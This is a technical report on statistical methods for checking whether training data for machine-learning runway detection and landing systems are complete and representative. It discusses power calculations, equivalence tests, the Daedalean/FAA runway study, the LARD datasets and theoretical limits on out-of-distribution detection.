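To measure false alarms, developers need inputs from inside the domain that they did not use to build the discriminator. Balduzzi and colleagues held out a random selection of images, but some of these were taken a fraction of a second before or after a training image. They therefore also held out whole approaches, and every approach to certain runways. A discriminator should be tested in all three ways. Only the last test can show whether it wrongly flags an unfamiliar but acceptable airfield as outside the domain.

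It also matters which valid inputs the discriminator rejects. In the examples Balduzzi and colleagues show, the runways were hard to see, very far away or very close. If developers used the same discriminator to clean a dataset, they would probably remove the edge cases they most need to keep.

Balduzzi and colleagues suggest three kinds of input from outside the domain: images from environments the system isn't designed for, images with aberrations, and crops with no runway. Their published test used only the crops, so it provides little evidence about a cracked lens or a night approach. Developers should report a separate miss rate for each kind. They should also include inputs that are only just outside the domain, such as an approach with the sun at 4 degrees when the limit is 5, because a test with only obviously wrong images is too easy.

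A discriminator can detect every test input and still have a nonzero miss rate. If it misses 1% of some kind of input, it still has about a 5% chance of catching 300 independent examples in a row. In general, catching all n independent examples shows only that the miss rate is below about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

A discriminator that judges whole datasets needs whole datasets as test cases. Developers can make these from a large pool of approaches:

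1. Draw two separate sets of approaches at random, run the test, and repeat this 1,000 times. The share of rejections estimates the false alarm rate, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points if the true rate is 5%.
2. Remove a known condition, such as low sun, from one of the sets and repeat. The share of acceptances estimates the miss rate for that gap.
3. Repeat with only part of the condition removed, and with gaps that do not correspond to any listed parameter, such as a missing type of background.

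The MLEAP Consortium tested its methods in similar stages, starting with toy datasets to check that the tools worked, then moving to larger datasets its experimenters knew well, and finally to aviation data. Familiar data made it easier to judge whether a method's conclusions were right. Planting a gap in the data helps in the same way, because developers know exactly what the discriminator should find.

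### How much data it takes to find a gap

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a stated difference, which equals one minus the miss rate for that difference. Developers can often calculate it before collecting data.

Suppose the dataset lacks a region that holds 1% of operational inputs, but otherwise matches the reference. Even a classifier that recognised the region perfectly would be right about all the dataset images but only 1% of the reference images, which gives an accuracy of 50.5%.

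To keep false alarms at 5%, the test rejects the dataset only if the accuracy on n held-out images is more than 1.645 standard deviations above 50%, where one standard deviation is 0.5/√n. For 80% power, the expected accuracy must be another 0.842 standard deviations higher, so

0.005 = (1.645 + 0.842) · 0.5/√n

which gives n ≈ 62,000.

Counting needs far fewer images. The developers use separate data to identify the suspicious region, then count how many held-out images from each side fall in it. With 1,000 images from each side, they should expect ten from the reference and none from the dataset. If the two sets had the same distribution, each image in the region would be equally likely to come from either side. The probability that five images in the region all came from the reference would then be (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, which is low enough to reject the hypothesis that the distributions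 are the same. With 1,000 images from each side, there is a 97% chance that at least five reference images fall in the region. About 670 from each side would be enough for 80% power.

| Share of operation missing from the dataset | Best possible accuracy | Held-out images needed to test accuracy | Held-out images needed to compare counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 620 | 130 |
| 1% | 50.5% | 62,000 | 1,300 |
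| 0.1% | 50.05% | 6.2 million | 13,000 |

Even when the two tests use the same classifier and the same answers, the accuracy test is weaker because its standard deviation includes chance variation from all the images, almost all of which lie outside the gap. Developers who prefer to report accuracy can avoid this weakness by keeping the classifier's answers fixed and shuffling the labels of the held-out images. If the classifier gives only yes-or-no answers, this test is equivalent to comparing the counts.

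The counts in the table assume that the classifier has found the region perfectly. This is hard because a training set with 1,000 reference images has only about ten examples from a region that holds 1% of inputs. If the classifier flags half the images in the region and 1% of those outside it, the developers need about 6,300 held-out images from each side. Real discriminators can perform much worse than a perfect classifier, as they did when Rabanser and colleagues removed examples of a class.

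Developers must also choose the region using separate data from the images they test it on. Any two samples differ somewhere by chance, so if developers search the held-out images for the largest difference and then test it on the same images, they will find far too many gaps.

A pass means little unless the developers state the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real gap. If they test the discriminator's accuracy on 2,000 held-out images, the power against a 1% gap is about 12%. A dataset with the gap would then pass 88% of the time and a perfect one 95% of the time, so a pass is hardly any evidence that the gap is absent. With 80% power, a perfect dataset would be nearly five times as likely to pass as one with the gap.

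The usual 5% false alarm rate and 20% miss rate seem the wrong way round for a safety check. With the same 62,000 images, developers could accept 20% false alarms and reduce misses to 5%. Cutting false alarms to 1% without adding data would raise the miss rate from 20% to 44%.

### Why 21,600 frames can count as 80

These calculations assume independent images. Balduzzi and colleagues recorded about 40 approaches in Florida, each lasting about 90 seconds, at six frames a second. That gives about 21,600 frames, which they round to 20,000, but the frames contain much less information than the same number of independent images would.

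A common approximation for the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where n is the total number of frames, m is the number in each approach, and r is the correlation between two frames from the same approach. With m = 540 and an assumed r of 0.5, the denominator is 270.5 and the 21,600 frames count as about 80 independent samples, or two per approach. With r at 0.1 they would count as about 390, and with r at 1 as 40.

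The correlation, r, depends on what the developers are measuring. The sun moves less than half a degree in 90 seconds, so for sun height r is close to 1 and each approach counts as about one independent sample. Distance to the runway changes throughout every approach, so r is much lower. For weather, even 40 may be too high, since the team collected all the approaches on three flights. For surroundings, the number of runways matters more, and 25 of the approaches were to the same one.

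Ignoring the correlation between frames makes the false alarm rate far too high. If 21,600 frames carry only as much information as 80 independent ones, an ordinary two-bin chi-squared test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% will reject a representative collection about 90% of the time. Collecting more frames per second raises the false alarm rate further.

Balduzzi and colleagues also measured how long their network's errors stay correlated within an approach, and found averages of about 3 seconds. This implies about 30 independent errors per approach, or 1,200 for the whole Florida collection, compared with 80. However, their calculation first subtracts the average error for each approach, so it ignores any error that lasts the whole approach. It also concerns the network's errors, which may vary faster than the scene.

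Even this short correlation weakens a performance guarantee considerably. In an illustrative calculation, Balduzzi and colleagues assume a million independent test images and bound the network's average error to within 0.029, in units of its predicted uncertainty. They estimate that collecting the images would take 46 hours of flight at six frames a second, or 9 hours at 30 frames a second but with less diversity. If errors stay correlated for 3 seconds, 46 hours contain only about 55,000 independent errors, and the bound widens to 0.12. The 9-hour collection has the same number of images, but its bound would be about 0.27.

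Cima and colleagues point out that errors are more likely to persist from one frame to the next where training data are scarce. A monitor may also miss several frames in a row. If it misses 10% of foggy frames and the misses are independent, the chance of missing ten in a row is one in ten billion. If the fog that causes one miss also causes misses in the frames that follow, the chance could be close to 10%.

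A shortage of independent approaches limits any test, however good. If 1% of approaches take place in some condition, a representative sample of 40 has only a 33% chance of including at least one such approach. The developers would need about 670 approaches from each side to find such a gap by counting, because each approach counts only once.

### Many tests and repeated tests

If developers test 20 independent parameters at the 5% level, a perfect dataset has a 64% chance of failing at least one test. The simplest correction is to divide the level by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% for each test and keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5% or less. The correction also works for related parameters, such as brightness and sun height, but it is then stricter than necessary.

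The correction reduces power unless the developers collect more data, but the amount needed grows slowly with the number of tests. For a test like the accuracy test above, running 20 tests requires about 2.2 times as many images as running one with the same power, and testing all 190 pairs of the 20 parameters requires about three times as many. Holm's method, which relaxes the limit after each rejection, can identify more of the parameters at fault, but it doesn't change whether the dataset fails overall.

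Repeating a test until the dataset passes raises the chance of missing a real gap. Suppose a discriminator misses a certain gap 20% of the time. If the developers try five fresh reference samples and report the best result, a dataset with that gap has a 67% chance of passing at least once. Trying several embeddings or thresholds has a similar effect, though a smaller one if their results are closely related.

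Balduzzi and colleagues want developers to show that they used the same metrics and targets in every training experiment, and to record the purpose and expected result of each. These rules would suit discriminators equally well. An assessor should ask how many tests the developers ran, as well as which one the dataset passed.

Developers can reasonably retest after adding data to fill a gap, but they should use new reference images. If they chose the extra flights by looking at the old reference sample, they have in effect fitted the dataset to that sample, and the dataset may pass against it but fail against other images from the same domain.

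### Showing that a difference is small enough

Stefani and colleagues report that DM-07-2, EASA's anticipated means of compliance for representativeness, is expected to involve goodness-of-fit tests. These tests start by assuming that the dataset matches the reference, so passing one does not prove a match, and a dataset can fail one because of a difference that does not matter.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. Developers choose a margin, the largest difference they can tolerate between the dataset and the reference. They assume the true difference is at least that large, and accept the dataset only if the evidence contradicts this. The usual method uses two one-sided tests. If low sun makes up 10% of the reference and the margin is 2 percentage points, one test must show that its share of the dataset is above 8% and the other that it is below 12%. With each test at the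 5% level, this is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between 8% and 12%.

| Independent images | Low-sun share in dataset | Ordinary test | 90% confidence interval | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7.4% | Pass | 5.5% to 9.3% | Not shown |
| 500 | 9.8% | Pass | 7.6% to 12.0% | Not shown |
| 5,000 | 9.8% | Pass | 9.1% to 10.5% | Shown |
| 200,000 | 9.8% | Fail | 9.7% to 9.9% | Shown |

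The ordinary test passes a dataset with a quarter too few low-sun images because the sample is small, and fails a nearly perfect dataset because the sample is large. The equivalence test avoids both mistakes, and developers can no longer improve their chances of passing by collecting too little data.

Showing equivalence can take many flights. If the true share is exactly 10%, the developers need about 1,900 independent images for an 80% chance of showing it. Each approach counts as only one independent image for sun height, so they would need 1,900 approaches, or more than 140 flights at the rate of the Florida campaign. Where they can, developers may do better to choose which conditions to collect and correct the proportions with known weights.

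Developers should choose the margin based on its effect on safety. If a model fails on 30% of low-sun images and 1% of others, an error of 2 percentage points in the low-sun share changes the estimated overall failure rate by about 0.6 percentage points. To keep that change below 0.3 percentage points, the margin must be about 1 percentage point. Before they have a model, developers can assume the worst case, in which it always fails under a low sun and never otherwise. The margin then equals the change they can tolerate in the overall failure rate.

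Rare conditions need a relative margin. If fog makes up 0.1% of the reference, a dataset with no fog is well within a margin of 2 percentage points. The developers might instead require evidence that fog is at least half as common in the dataset as in the reference. This takes about 18,000 independent images for 80% power, if the dataset's share of fog matches the reference.

Equivalence tests on several parameters don't need a correction for multiple testing, provided the dataset must pass every test. If any parameter is outside its margin, the chance of wrongly accepting the dataset is at most 5%. However, this requirement makes good datasets harder to accept. With 20 independent tests that each have 80% power, a perfect dataset would pass them all only about 1% of the time. Each test needs nearly 99% power to give the dataset an 80% chance of passing all 20.

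Developers can apply the same idea to a classifier by putting an upper limit on its accuracy. If it scores 50.3% on 62,000 independent held-out images, the 95% upper limit is about 50.6%, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.2% of operational inputs. This limit covers only the differences that this classifier can detect, and a better one might find more. So developers should also deliberately remove a region of about that size from the dataset and retrain the classifier. If it can't detect the missing region, its low score on the real dataset is not evidence that the dataset is complete.

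## What the checks showed on runway landing systems

Balduzzi and colleagues documented their runway landing system, from its stated limits to its errors on unfamiliar runways. Daedalean and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) studied the system from September 2020 to September 2021, mainly as a way to guide pilots of light aircraft.

After the first network finds the runway, the software resizes the crop around it to 128 by 128 pixels. Each of the ensemble's four networks then estimates six quantities from the crop. These include the coordinates of the vanishing point, where the runway's two sides would meet if extended into the distance. They also include the threshold distance, measured in the image from the vanishing point to the near end of the runway. Ordinary software then calculates the aircraft's position from the six estimates and the runway's width, which it gets from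 a database.

### Limits and data

The table gives a selection of the system's limits.

| Operating parameter | Limit |
|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 0.3 to 2 nautical miles |
| Height above the ground | 100 to 2,300 feet |
| Glide slope angle | 2.5° to 8° |
| Sideways deviation | Up to 5° |
| Height of the sun | More than 5° above the horizon |
| Visibility | At least 4 km |
| Image brightness | 30 to 140 |
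| Image contrast | 25 to 95 |
| Image sharpness | Above 4.5 |

The developers also tracked season, weather, runway size and the terrain around the runway. They had ranges to check the data against but published no joint distribution for all these parameters, though they accepted that the concept of operations should supply one.

They labelled more than 200,000 real images from 14 airports in Europe and the United States. Labelling took about 20 seconds per image, or more than 1,100 hours in total. They added more than 30,000 synthetic images and used about 85% of each kind for training. Cropping, rotating and recolouring these images produced about 100 million training samples but did not add any airports to the dataset.

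For validation, they set aside six sets of about 2,000 images each. One was a random selection of real images, which could closely resemble training images, and another was a random selection of synthetic ones. Three contained whole approaches to runways that also appeared in the training data, at Buochs in Switzerland, Brno in the Czech Republic and an airfield in Florida. The last contained approaches to runways that the developers had excluded from training.

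They did not collect a final test set, because the system was still being designed and a suitable set would have taken too much time and money. They had to use the validation sets instead. Since developers use validation results to choose between models, even the results on excluded runways may slightly overstate performance.

### Seven hundred cells out of a thousand

Balduzzi and colleagues measured coverage by dividing each of three position parameters into ten intervals, which gives 1,000 cells. About 700 contained at least one real image, so coverage was 70%. The empty cells corresponded to situations that are dangerous to fly, such as a steep approach from well off to one side.

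The danger explains why the data are missing, but they are still needed, because the system is supposed to work on a steep, off-centre approach if it is inside the stated limits. The developers suggested filling such gaps with altered or synthetic images, but rightly left both out of the coverage figure.

The 70% also depends on the number of parameters counted. Adding the aircraft's three orientation angles, with ten intervals each, would give a million cells. Even if 200,000 images each fell in a different cell, they would cover only 20% of the cells.

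Charts of other parameters showed that the data also had too little bad weather, no runways wider than 50 metres and no desert surroundings. Few images had the sun more than 70° above the horizon, but the developers considered this gap harmless because a sun at 70° affects the camera in much the same way as one at 90°. Overall, they judged the data "not complete enough".

The researchers did not test whether the dataset's proportions matched those in service. Most images came from fairly straight approaches at ordinary angles, which the researchers welcomed because they expected service to be similar. That is plausible, but they left estimating the true distribution to a production-level analysis.

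### Errors on familiar and unfamiliar runways

The most informative results come from a model partway through training. The table gives its errors in the threshold distance. The last column gives the share of errors in the vanishing point's vertical position that were within one standard deviation, using the standard deviation the model estimated.

| Validation set | Median threshold error (pixels) | 95th percentile (pixels) | Vertical errors within stated uncertainty |
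|---|---|---|---|
| Real images similar to the training set | 1.6 | 18.3 | 73% |
| Synthetic images | 0.8 | 7.1 | 88% |
| New approaches at Buochs | 1.1 | 31.9 | 81% |
| New approaches in Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 54% |
| New approaches at Brno | 5.8 | 51.6 | 23% |
| Runways excluded from training | 17.3 | 312.5 | 23% |

The median error was about eleven times larger on excluded runways than on images similar to the training set. Misplacing the vanishing point probably caused most of the increase, since the threshold distance is measured from that point and the median error in the point's vertical position was 16.8 pixels.

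The model's uncertainty estimates were also too low on unfamiliar images. If errors follow a normal distribution and the stated uncertainty is right, about 68% of them should be within one standard deviation. The 73% on familiar images means that the stated uncertainty was slightly too high there. The 23% on unfamiliar images means that errors were typically about 3.4 times as large as the model indicated, assuming that they were centred on zero.

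These numbers need some caution because the model had completed 275 rounds of training, while the developers' runs could last up to 1,000. The excluded-runway set was also small. Its 2,000 images would cover fewer than four approaches at about 540 frames each, unless the developers sampled the frames sparsely. One or two unusual runways could account for much of the error.

But the general problem seems real. Balduzzi and colleagues later checked the distribution of errors and found that those on unseen runways were still more spread out and biased. They concluded that the model had "memorized some aspects of the runways" it was trained on, and proposed collecting data on more runways, simplifying the model or altering the training images more aggressively.

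The results for Brno complicate this explanation. The training data included that runway, yet the model was as overconfident on new approaches to it as on the excluded runways, so having some images of a runway does not always prevent overconfidence. The developers did not explain why this happened. The cause could be the light, the flight path or something else about those approaches. Finding out would require several held-out approaches to each runway, flown on different days.

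The coverage analysis could not have predicted these failures. Approaches to a single runway could fill all 1,000 position cells and give 100% coverage. For features of the runway or its surroundings, the useful sample size is closer to the number of airports. If 5% of airports have a feature that confuses the model, 14 randomly chosen airports would have a 49% chance of including none with that feature. The developers would need 59 airports for a 95% chance of including at least one.

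A random split of the images would also have hidden the problem, because it would have given the 1.6-pixel figure. Only withholding whole runways revealed it. Testing on the synthetic images didn't reveal it either, since the model performed better on them than on the real ones.

The developers also blurred parts of the images to find out which parts the network used. Blurring the runway usually increased the errors much more than blurring the background, which suggests that the network relied mostly on the runway. But the Buochs, Brno and Florida approaches they tested were all to runways in the training data, so the experiment cannot show which details cause the network's errors on a new runway.

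### A guarantee without the worst runway

For their illustrative performance guarantee, Balduzzi and colleagues assumed that new test images would give the same average errors as their validation data. They first removed one runway from those data because its errors were noticeably biased and would have skewed the later analysis of the system. They disclosed the removal and thought the bias most likely came from a lack of training data.

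Removing the runway makes the example easier to follow, but it limits the estimate, and so the guarantee, to runways on which the model has no large bias. A pilot approaching a new airport cannot know whether its runway is one of those. In a real certification, the developers would have to keep the removed runway in the test data, or find a way to identify such runways beforehand and exclude them from service.

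Combining results from different runways can hide the same problem. The ensemble appeared to overestimate its uncertainty across the validation data as a whole, but the results for separate sets show that a model can do this on average and still be badly overconfident at particular places. Developers should report errors and uncertainty for each runway as well as for all of them together.

### What the two monitors could detect

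The system's design includes two monitors for out-of-distribution inputs. The first, a fixed-limit monitor, uses ordinary software to check the aircraft's rough position, from satellite navigation and motion sensors, against the operating limits. It also checks measures of image quality, such as brightness and contrast. Its limits can come from the requirements or from the range of values in the development data. This monitor is easy to understand, but an unfamiliar runway in good light would pass every check. The developers did not publish its error rates.

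The ensemble monitor uses the variance predicted by the four networks. For a crop x, network k predicts a list of six values γₖ and a 6 × 6 covariance matrix Vₖ, which describes the uncertainty in those values. The combined covariance is

V = ¼ Σ (Vₖ + γₖγₖᵀ) − γ̄γ̄ᵀ

where γ̄ is the average of the four predictions. For any one of the six quantities, this is the average of the four stated variances plus the variance between the four predictions. The monitor then calculates the score

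s(x) = ‖ Vᵢⱼ / (σᵢσⱼ) ‖

where σᵢ² is the average variance of quantity i over the training images. Dividing by σᵢσⱼ puts pixels and angles on a common scale. The norm reduces the matrix to one number, its largest eigenvalue, and the monitor rejects the crop if this exceeds a cut-off.

For the threshold distance alone, if the four networks predict 40, 41, 42 and 45 pixels and each outputs a variance of 4, the variance between the predictions is 3.5 and the total is 7.5. Dividing by a training average of 5 gives a score of 1.5. If all four networks predict 42, the score falls to 0.8. It would still be 0.8 if the true distance were 59, because the score measures disagreement and predicted uncertainty, not error.

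The four networks could easily be wrong on the same inputs, because they share a design and training data and differ only in their random starting weights. Balduzzi and colleagues assumed that the networks would fail in different ways, but accepted that a full assessment would have to justify that assumption.

At the chosen cut-off, the monitor rejected 3.6% of valid crops, and 1.4% of the crops it accepted contained no runway. These results are good for catching the first network's false detections, but they are little evidence of how the monitor handles unfamiliar runways. Such runways are part of the operational domain, so a monitor that rejected all of them would make the system useless at most airports. The monitor should reject only those on which the networks are unreliable, but the low stated uncertainty on excluded runways suggests that it might often fail to do this.

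The developers switched off the out-of-distribution detection for the March 2021 flights in Florida because it was unfinished. The flights included two runways at Vero Beach that were not in the training data. On one, the system worked well in two of four approaches. In the other two, it gave no guidance because a parallel runway came into view first and the system did not establish a track on the intended runway. On the other runway, it performed well in all three approaches, although an incorrect runway width in the database made it slightly underestimate the distance.

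These results are more encouraging than the excluded-runway figures. But they come from one airport, on the same coast as some of the training runways, and the system smoothed its estimates over time before displaying them. Between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway, which is the kind of input the ensemble monitor was meant to catch.

### The FAA's 2026 safety argument

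In July 2026, the FAA examined another, more demanding runway example. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) considers a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown. "DAL A" is the most stringent design assurance level, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

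The approach builds a safety argument from separate premises, each of which needs its own evidence. Engineers must show that the requirements capture what users want, that the system meets them in the foreseeable operating conditions, and that nothing else in the system has an unacceptable effect. The development data must suit those operating conditions. Engineers then test the finished model on a logically independent set of qualification data. Development and qualification must not share data, which would rule out using validation sets in place of a final test set.

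Paul and colleagues explain what developers must show more clearly than how to show it. They do not prescribe a test for completeness, and they list efficient testing of representativeness in complex domains as an open question. They include a filter to keep unsuitable inputs away from each network, but leave open how to define an unsuitable image.

The example data show why counting images is not enough. They come from an existing public collection, with 179,327 training images and 26,396 test images, split almost equally between four conditions. The table gives the mean squared error, summed over the aircraft's sideways position and heading.

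| Test condition | Model trained on that condition | Model trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Afternoon | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Overcast | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Night | 21.6 | 15.7 |

Each condition has about 45,000 training images, so a coverage check would find no shortage of night images. But the combined model's error at night is about five times its average error in the other conditions. A harder condition may need more data than an easier one, so using the same minimum count for every condition could be misleading.

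However, more night images might not solve the problem. The models' creators reduced every image to an 8 × 16 grid of grey values to keep the network small, and this may discard information that the network needs in the dark. Adding daytime images did help, since the combined model did better at night than the model trained only on night images. The developers could retrain with half the night images and measure how much the error grows. If it hardly changes, they should look at the images' resolution before collecting more.

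A more serious limitation is that every image shows the same simulated runway, at Grant County International Airport. The test images can show that the model performs poorly at night, but not whether it works at other runways. Paul and colleagues used the data to develop their safety argument and did not claim that the dataset was complete. A real system would need evidence from many runways.

They partly address unexpected errors by using three cameras, each with its own network. If all three outputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles, the flight management system must announce a failure. This helps if the networks make different mistakes, but networks trained on the same runway may all give the same wrong answer, like the four networks in the earlier system.

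### LARD and a domain that software can check

A group of companies and research institutes in France has worked more directly on the data problem. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) released *LARD*, a public dataset for detecting runways, because no suitable one existed. Most of its images are synthetic, and the rest are hand-labelled frames from videos of real landings.

In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) used LARD to work out how to turn an operational design domain into image requirements. They began with a "landing approach cone", which sets ranges for the aircraft's distance, its vertical and sideways angles to the runway, and its pitch, roll and yaw. Geometry then determines where the runway can appear in the image. Experts add other properties, such as the brightness and contrast expected in the permitted weather.

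The result is a list of data quality requirements that treats completeness and representativeness separately. Each parameter needs a range and, where relevant, a distribution, which may depend on the airport. This is more useful than a general instruction to collect varied data, because software can check many of the requirements. The generator records the exact position used for each synthetic image, so nobody has to estimate it afterwards.

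*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) compared LARD's training images with the approach cone and found that only 7,868 of 12,212, or about 64%, were inside it. The researchers removed the others before training their model. Images from outside the domain may help a model learn, but they cannot fill gaps in the domain's coverage, so the original count overstated the amount of data relevant to completeness by more than half.

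The first version of LARD also had a narrow domain. It included only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial air traffic. A dataset could therefore have covered that domain completely and still left out most of the traffic. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) identify the single-runway restriction as a significant limitation and add that the original sampling produced unrealistic landings.

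Their new version covers 260 airports and about 980 runways. They divide the approach into three segments, from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway, and allow less roll as the aircraft gets closer. For each runway, they draw ten random positions and orientations in each segment. Five image generators, including two flight simulators, each render the same 30 views.

That should have given about 147,000 images, but only about 110,000 remained after quality control. The team discarded views from inside hillsides and images with missing markings or badly distorted runways. Discarding them was sensible, but it probably removed more images from mountainous areas and places with poor satellite coverage than from elsewhere. The developers should repeat the coverage check after cleaning the data and count the images for each airport separately.

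The dataset also contains far fewer distinct views than images. Thirty views of each of 980 runways make 29,400, however many programs render them. Using several programs helps prevent a model from relying on one program's textures, but it does not add new landing approaches.

### What has improved since 2021

The biggest improvement is the larger number of airports. Bougacha and colleagues reserve about half their airports for testing, so no test runway appears in the training data. In 2021, the runways excluded from training formed one small validation set. If the team had chosen its training airports at random, the chance that all of them (about 130) lacked a feature present at 5% of airports would be about 0.1%, compared with 49% for 14 airports.

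The dataset covers the world's 300 busiest airports, except those with poor images, so it suits airliners better than light aircraft using small airfields. It also includes only clear weather, partly because some of the generators cannot produce fog or night scenes. It covers runways much better than the 2021 project did, but provides weaker evidence about real cameras and bad weather.

A trial on real footage gives only weak evidence that the synthetic images are good enough. In *LARD 2.0*, a set of conference slides on the same project, Pagetti, Bougacha and colleagues (2025) describe training a detector on the new images and running it on a cockpit video of a landing at Lanzarote, an airport outside the dataset. They give no error rate, and one sunny landing would not be enough to estimate one. Repeating the trial on videos from a few dozen unfamiliar airports would be a much better test.

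There has been less progress on proportions. Bougacha and colleagues draw positions uniformly within each segment, which covers the approach cone well but doesn't give a realistic mix of landings, because real aircraft spend most of their time near the centre. Since the team knows how it drew the positions, developers can correct for this by weighting the test results, once they know how often aircraft occupy each part of the cone. The generator also accepts recorded flight paths, so developers could instead build a test set from real traffic. Either method would correct the mix of positions, but every image would still show clear weather.

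## When the operational distribution is poorly known

The LARD developers know which positions an aircraft can occupy on approach, but they would need traffic records to learn how often it occupies each one. This gap is fairly mild because they can list what they don't know. Gaps are harder to deal with if the developers left a condition off their list of parameters, if a rare event is missing from every flight they recorded, or if the domain changes after testing.

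*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, uses the economist Frank Knight's distinction between decisions under risk, where people know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and decisions under uncertainty, where they know only the outcomes. The paper describes safety assurance as an attempt to make decisions under risk wherever certainty is impossible. It also acknowledges that nobody can fully characterise the inputs to a system as complex as a self-driving car, so any measured failure rate is an approximation that depends on assumptions.

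The table shows how each kind of ignorance affects the tests.

| What the developers don't know | Runway example | What still works | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often listed conditions occur | The share of landings in fog | Counts and error rates for each region | Tests against one set of proportions, and any single overall error rate |
| Which parameters matter | Glare from a solar farm beside the runway | Discriminators on raw images, if the reference sample includes the condition | Every test on listed parameters |
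| Which rare events every sample has missed | A burst water main flooding the threshold | Estimates of the total probability of such events | Every comparison of the samples |
| How the domain will change | New runway lights with a different colour | The same tests, repeated on recent inputs | Results from before the change |

### A region that neither sample contains

Suppose a condition occurs on one approach in 1,000, and the dataset and the reference sample each contain 40 independent approaches. The chance that neither contains the condition is 0.999⁸⁰, or about 92%.

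If the training dataset and the operational sample both lack a condition, no test can reveal the gap by comparing them. Real samples that happen to miss the condition have exactly the same distribution as samples from an imaginary world where the condition never occurs and everything else keeps its relative frequency. Any test will therefore reject equally often in both cases. If its false alarm rate is 5% in the imaginary world, it also has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when the real samples miss the condition, and that alarm would have nothing to do with the gap.

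More data helps if the condition is merely rare, but not if everyone who collects data avoids it, as the flying school avoids fog. A claim about how the system handles fog must then be based on something other than the comparison, such as weather records, the physics of the camera or an assumption that foggy runways resemble clear ones.

Delseny and colleagues go further, writing that it is impossible to demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. This is right if the sample is the only evidence. A random draw from a complete list of landings would be representative by design, even if nobody knew the distribution beforehand, but no such list exists for future landings.

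### When out-of-distribution detection can be learned

Developers might hope that a runtime monitor will recognise unseen conditions as unfamiliar. Learning theorists study whether a monitor can learn to do this from valid examples alone.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended work they first published in 2022. In their setting, an algorithm trains only on in-distribution examples. It must then classify new inputs from that distribution and flag inputs from any other. They call the problem learnable if there is an algorithm whose expected error approaches the best achievable error for every pair of distributions under consideration as the training set grows.

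Ordinary supervised learning has guarantees of this kind that hold for any distribution, but Fang and colleagues proved that OOD detection does not. If valid and foreign inputs can overlap, the same training data can come from situations that require opposite decisions about the same image, and the algorithm cannot determine which situation it is in. Detection can remain impossible even without overlap. In that case, they found that fully connected neural networks can learn detection if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite.

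That condition technically holds for digital images, because a 512×512-pixel colour image can take only a finite number of values. But that number is 256^786,432, which has about 1.9 million digits, so a guarantee that depends on finiteness is no use for any dataset of realistic size. Fang and colleagues also found more encouraging conditions, including cases where foreign images clearly differ from valid ones in both content and style. They conclude that developers should not expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

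Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability by letting the number of examples needed depend on the distribution. This turned several negative results positive, but the absence of overlap was still not enough to guarantee learnability, because any finite sample is compatible with infinitely many boundaries between valid and foreign inputs. The table gives some of their results.

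| Assumption about valid and foreign inputs | Is detection learnable? | Can developers fix the sample size in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | Not in general | No |
| A known minimum distance separates them | Yes | Yes, if the valid region has a known maximum width |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one of them varies smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the valid region has a known maximum width |
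| They do not overlap, and the valid inputs have a density and fill a convex region | Yes | No, even with a known maximum width |

The minimum-distance result assumes that every foreign input is more than a distance τ from every valid one. Any input within τ of a training example must then be valid, so the detector accepts those inputs and rejects the rest. It never accepts a foreign input, and it wrongly rejects fewer valid ones as the training examples cover more of the valid region.

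Filling that region takes a great deal of data. If the region is 10τ wide in each dimension, dividing it into cells of width τ gives 1,000 cells in three dimensions and 10²⁰ in twenty. An embedding reduces the number of dimensions, but it may also place a foreign image close to a valid one, which would break the assumption. The developers can't check the assumption with valid images alone, because it concerns images they have never seen.

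Detectors may still be useful despite these proofs. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because real data have helpful structure and the proofs cover worst cases. But success on a benchmark shows only that the benchmark's data have that structure. For a runway system, someone would have to argue that unlisted conditions look different enough from ordinary approaches, and a half-flooded runway may not look different enough.

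### Density models that prefer foreign images

A model that estimates the probability density of valid images might seem to avoid these problems, because it could reject any low-density image without needing examples of what to reject.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, whose photographs show animals and vehicles, and then gave it pictures of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. A normalizing flow is a type of network that can calculate the density of each image exactly. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers averaged 2.39, where a lower figure means a higher density.

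The model therefore assigned a much higher likelihood to the house-number images than to images of the kind it had been trained on. Each image has 3,072 values, so the average difference is about 3,300 bits per image, or a factor of 2^3,300. The same thing happened with two other types of density model and several other pairs of datasets. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

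Much of the explanation lies in how varied the images are. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from an equation that earlier researchers derived. Let P be the distribution of valid images, Q that of foreign ones and M the model's estimate of P. The average log density of valid images minus that of foreign ones is

KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P)

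where H is entropy. If the model fits well, KL(P‖M) is small. The first term favours the valid images, but if the foreign images are much simpler, H(Q) − H(P) can be negative enough to outweigh it. The model then prefers the foreign images even though it has learned P almost perfectly.

A density model could therefore miss fog as easily as an autoencoder could. If trained only on clear approaches, it might assign a foggy approach a higher likelihood than any in its training data, so the monitor would report its highest confidence for the missing condition.

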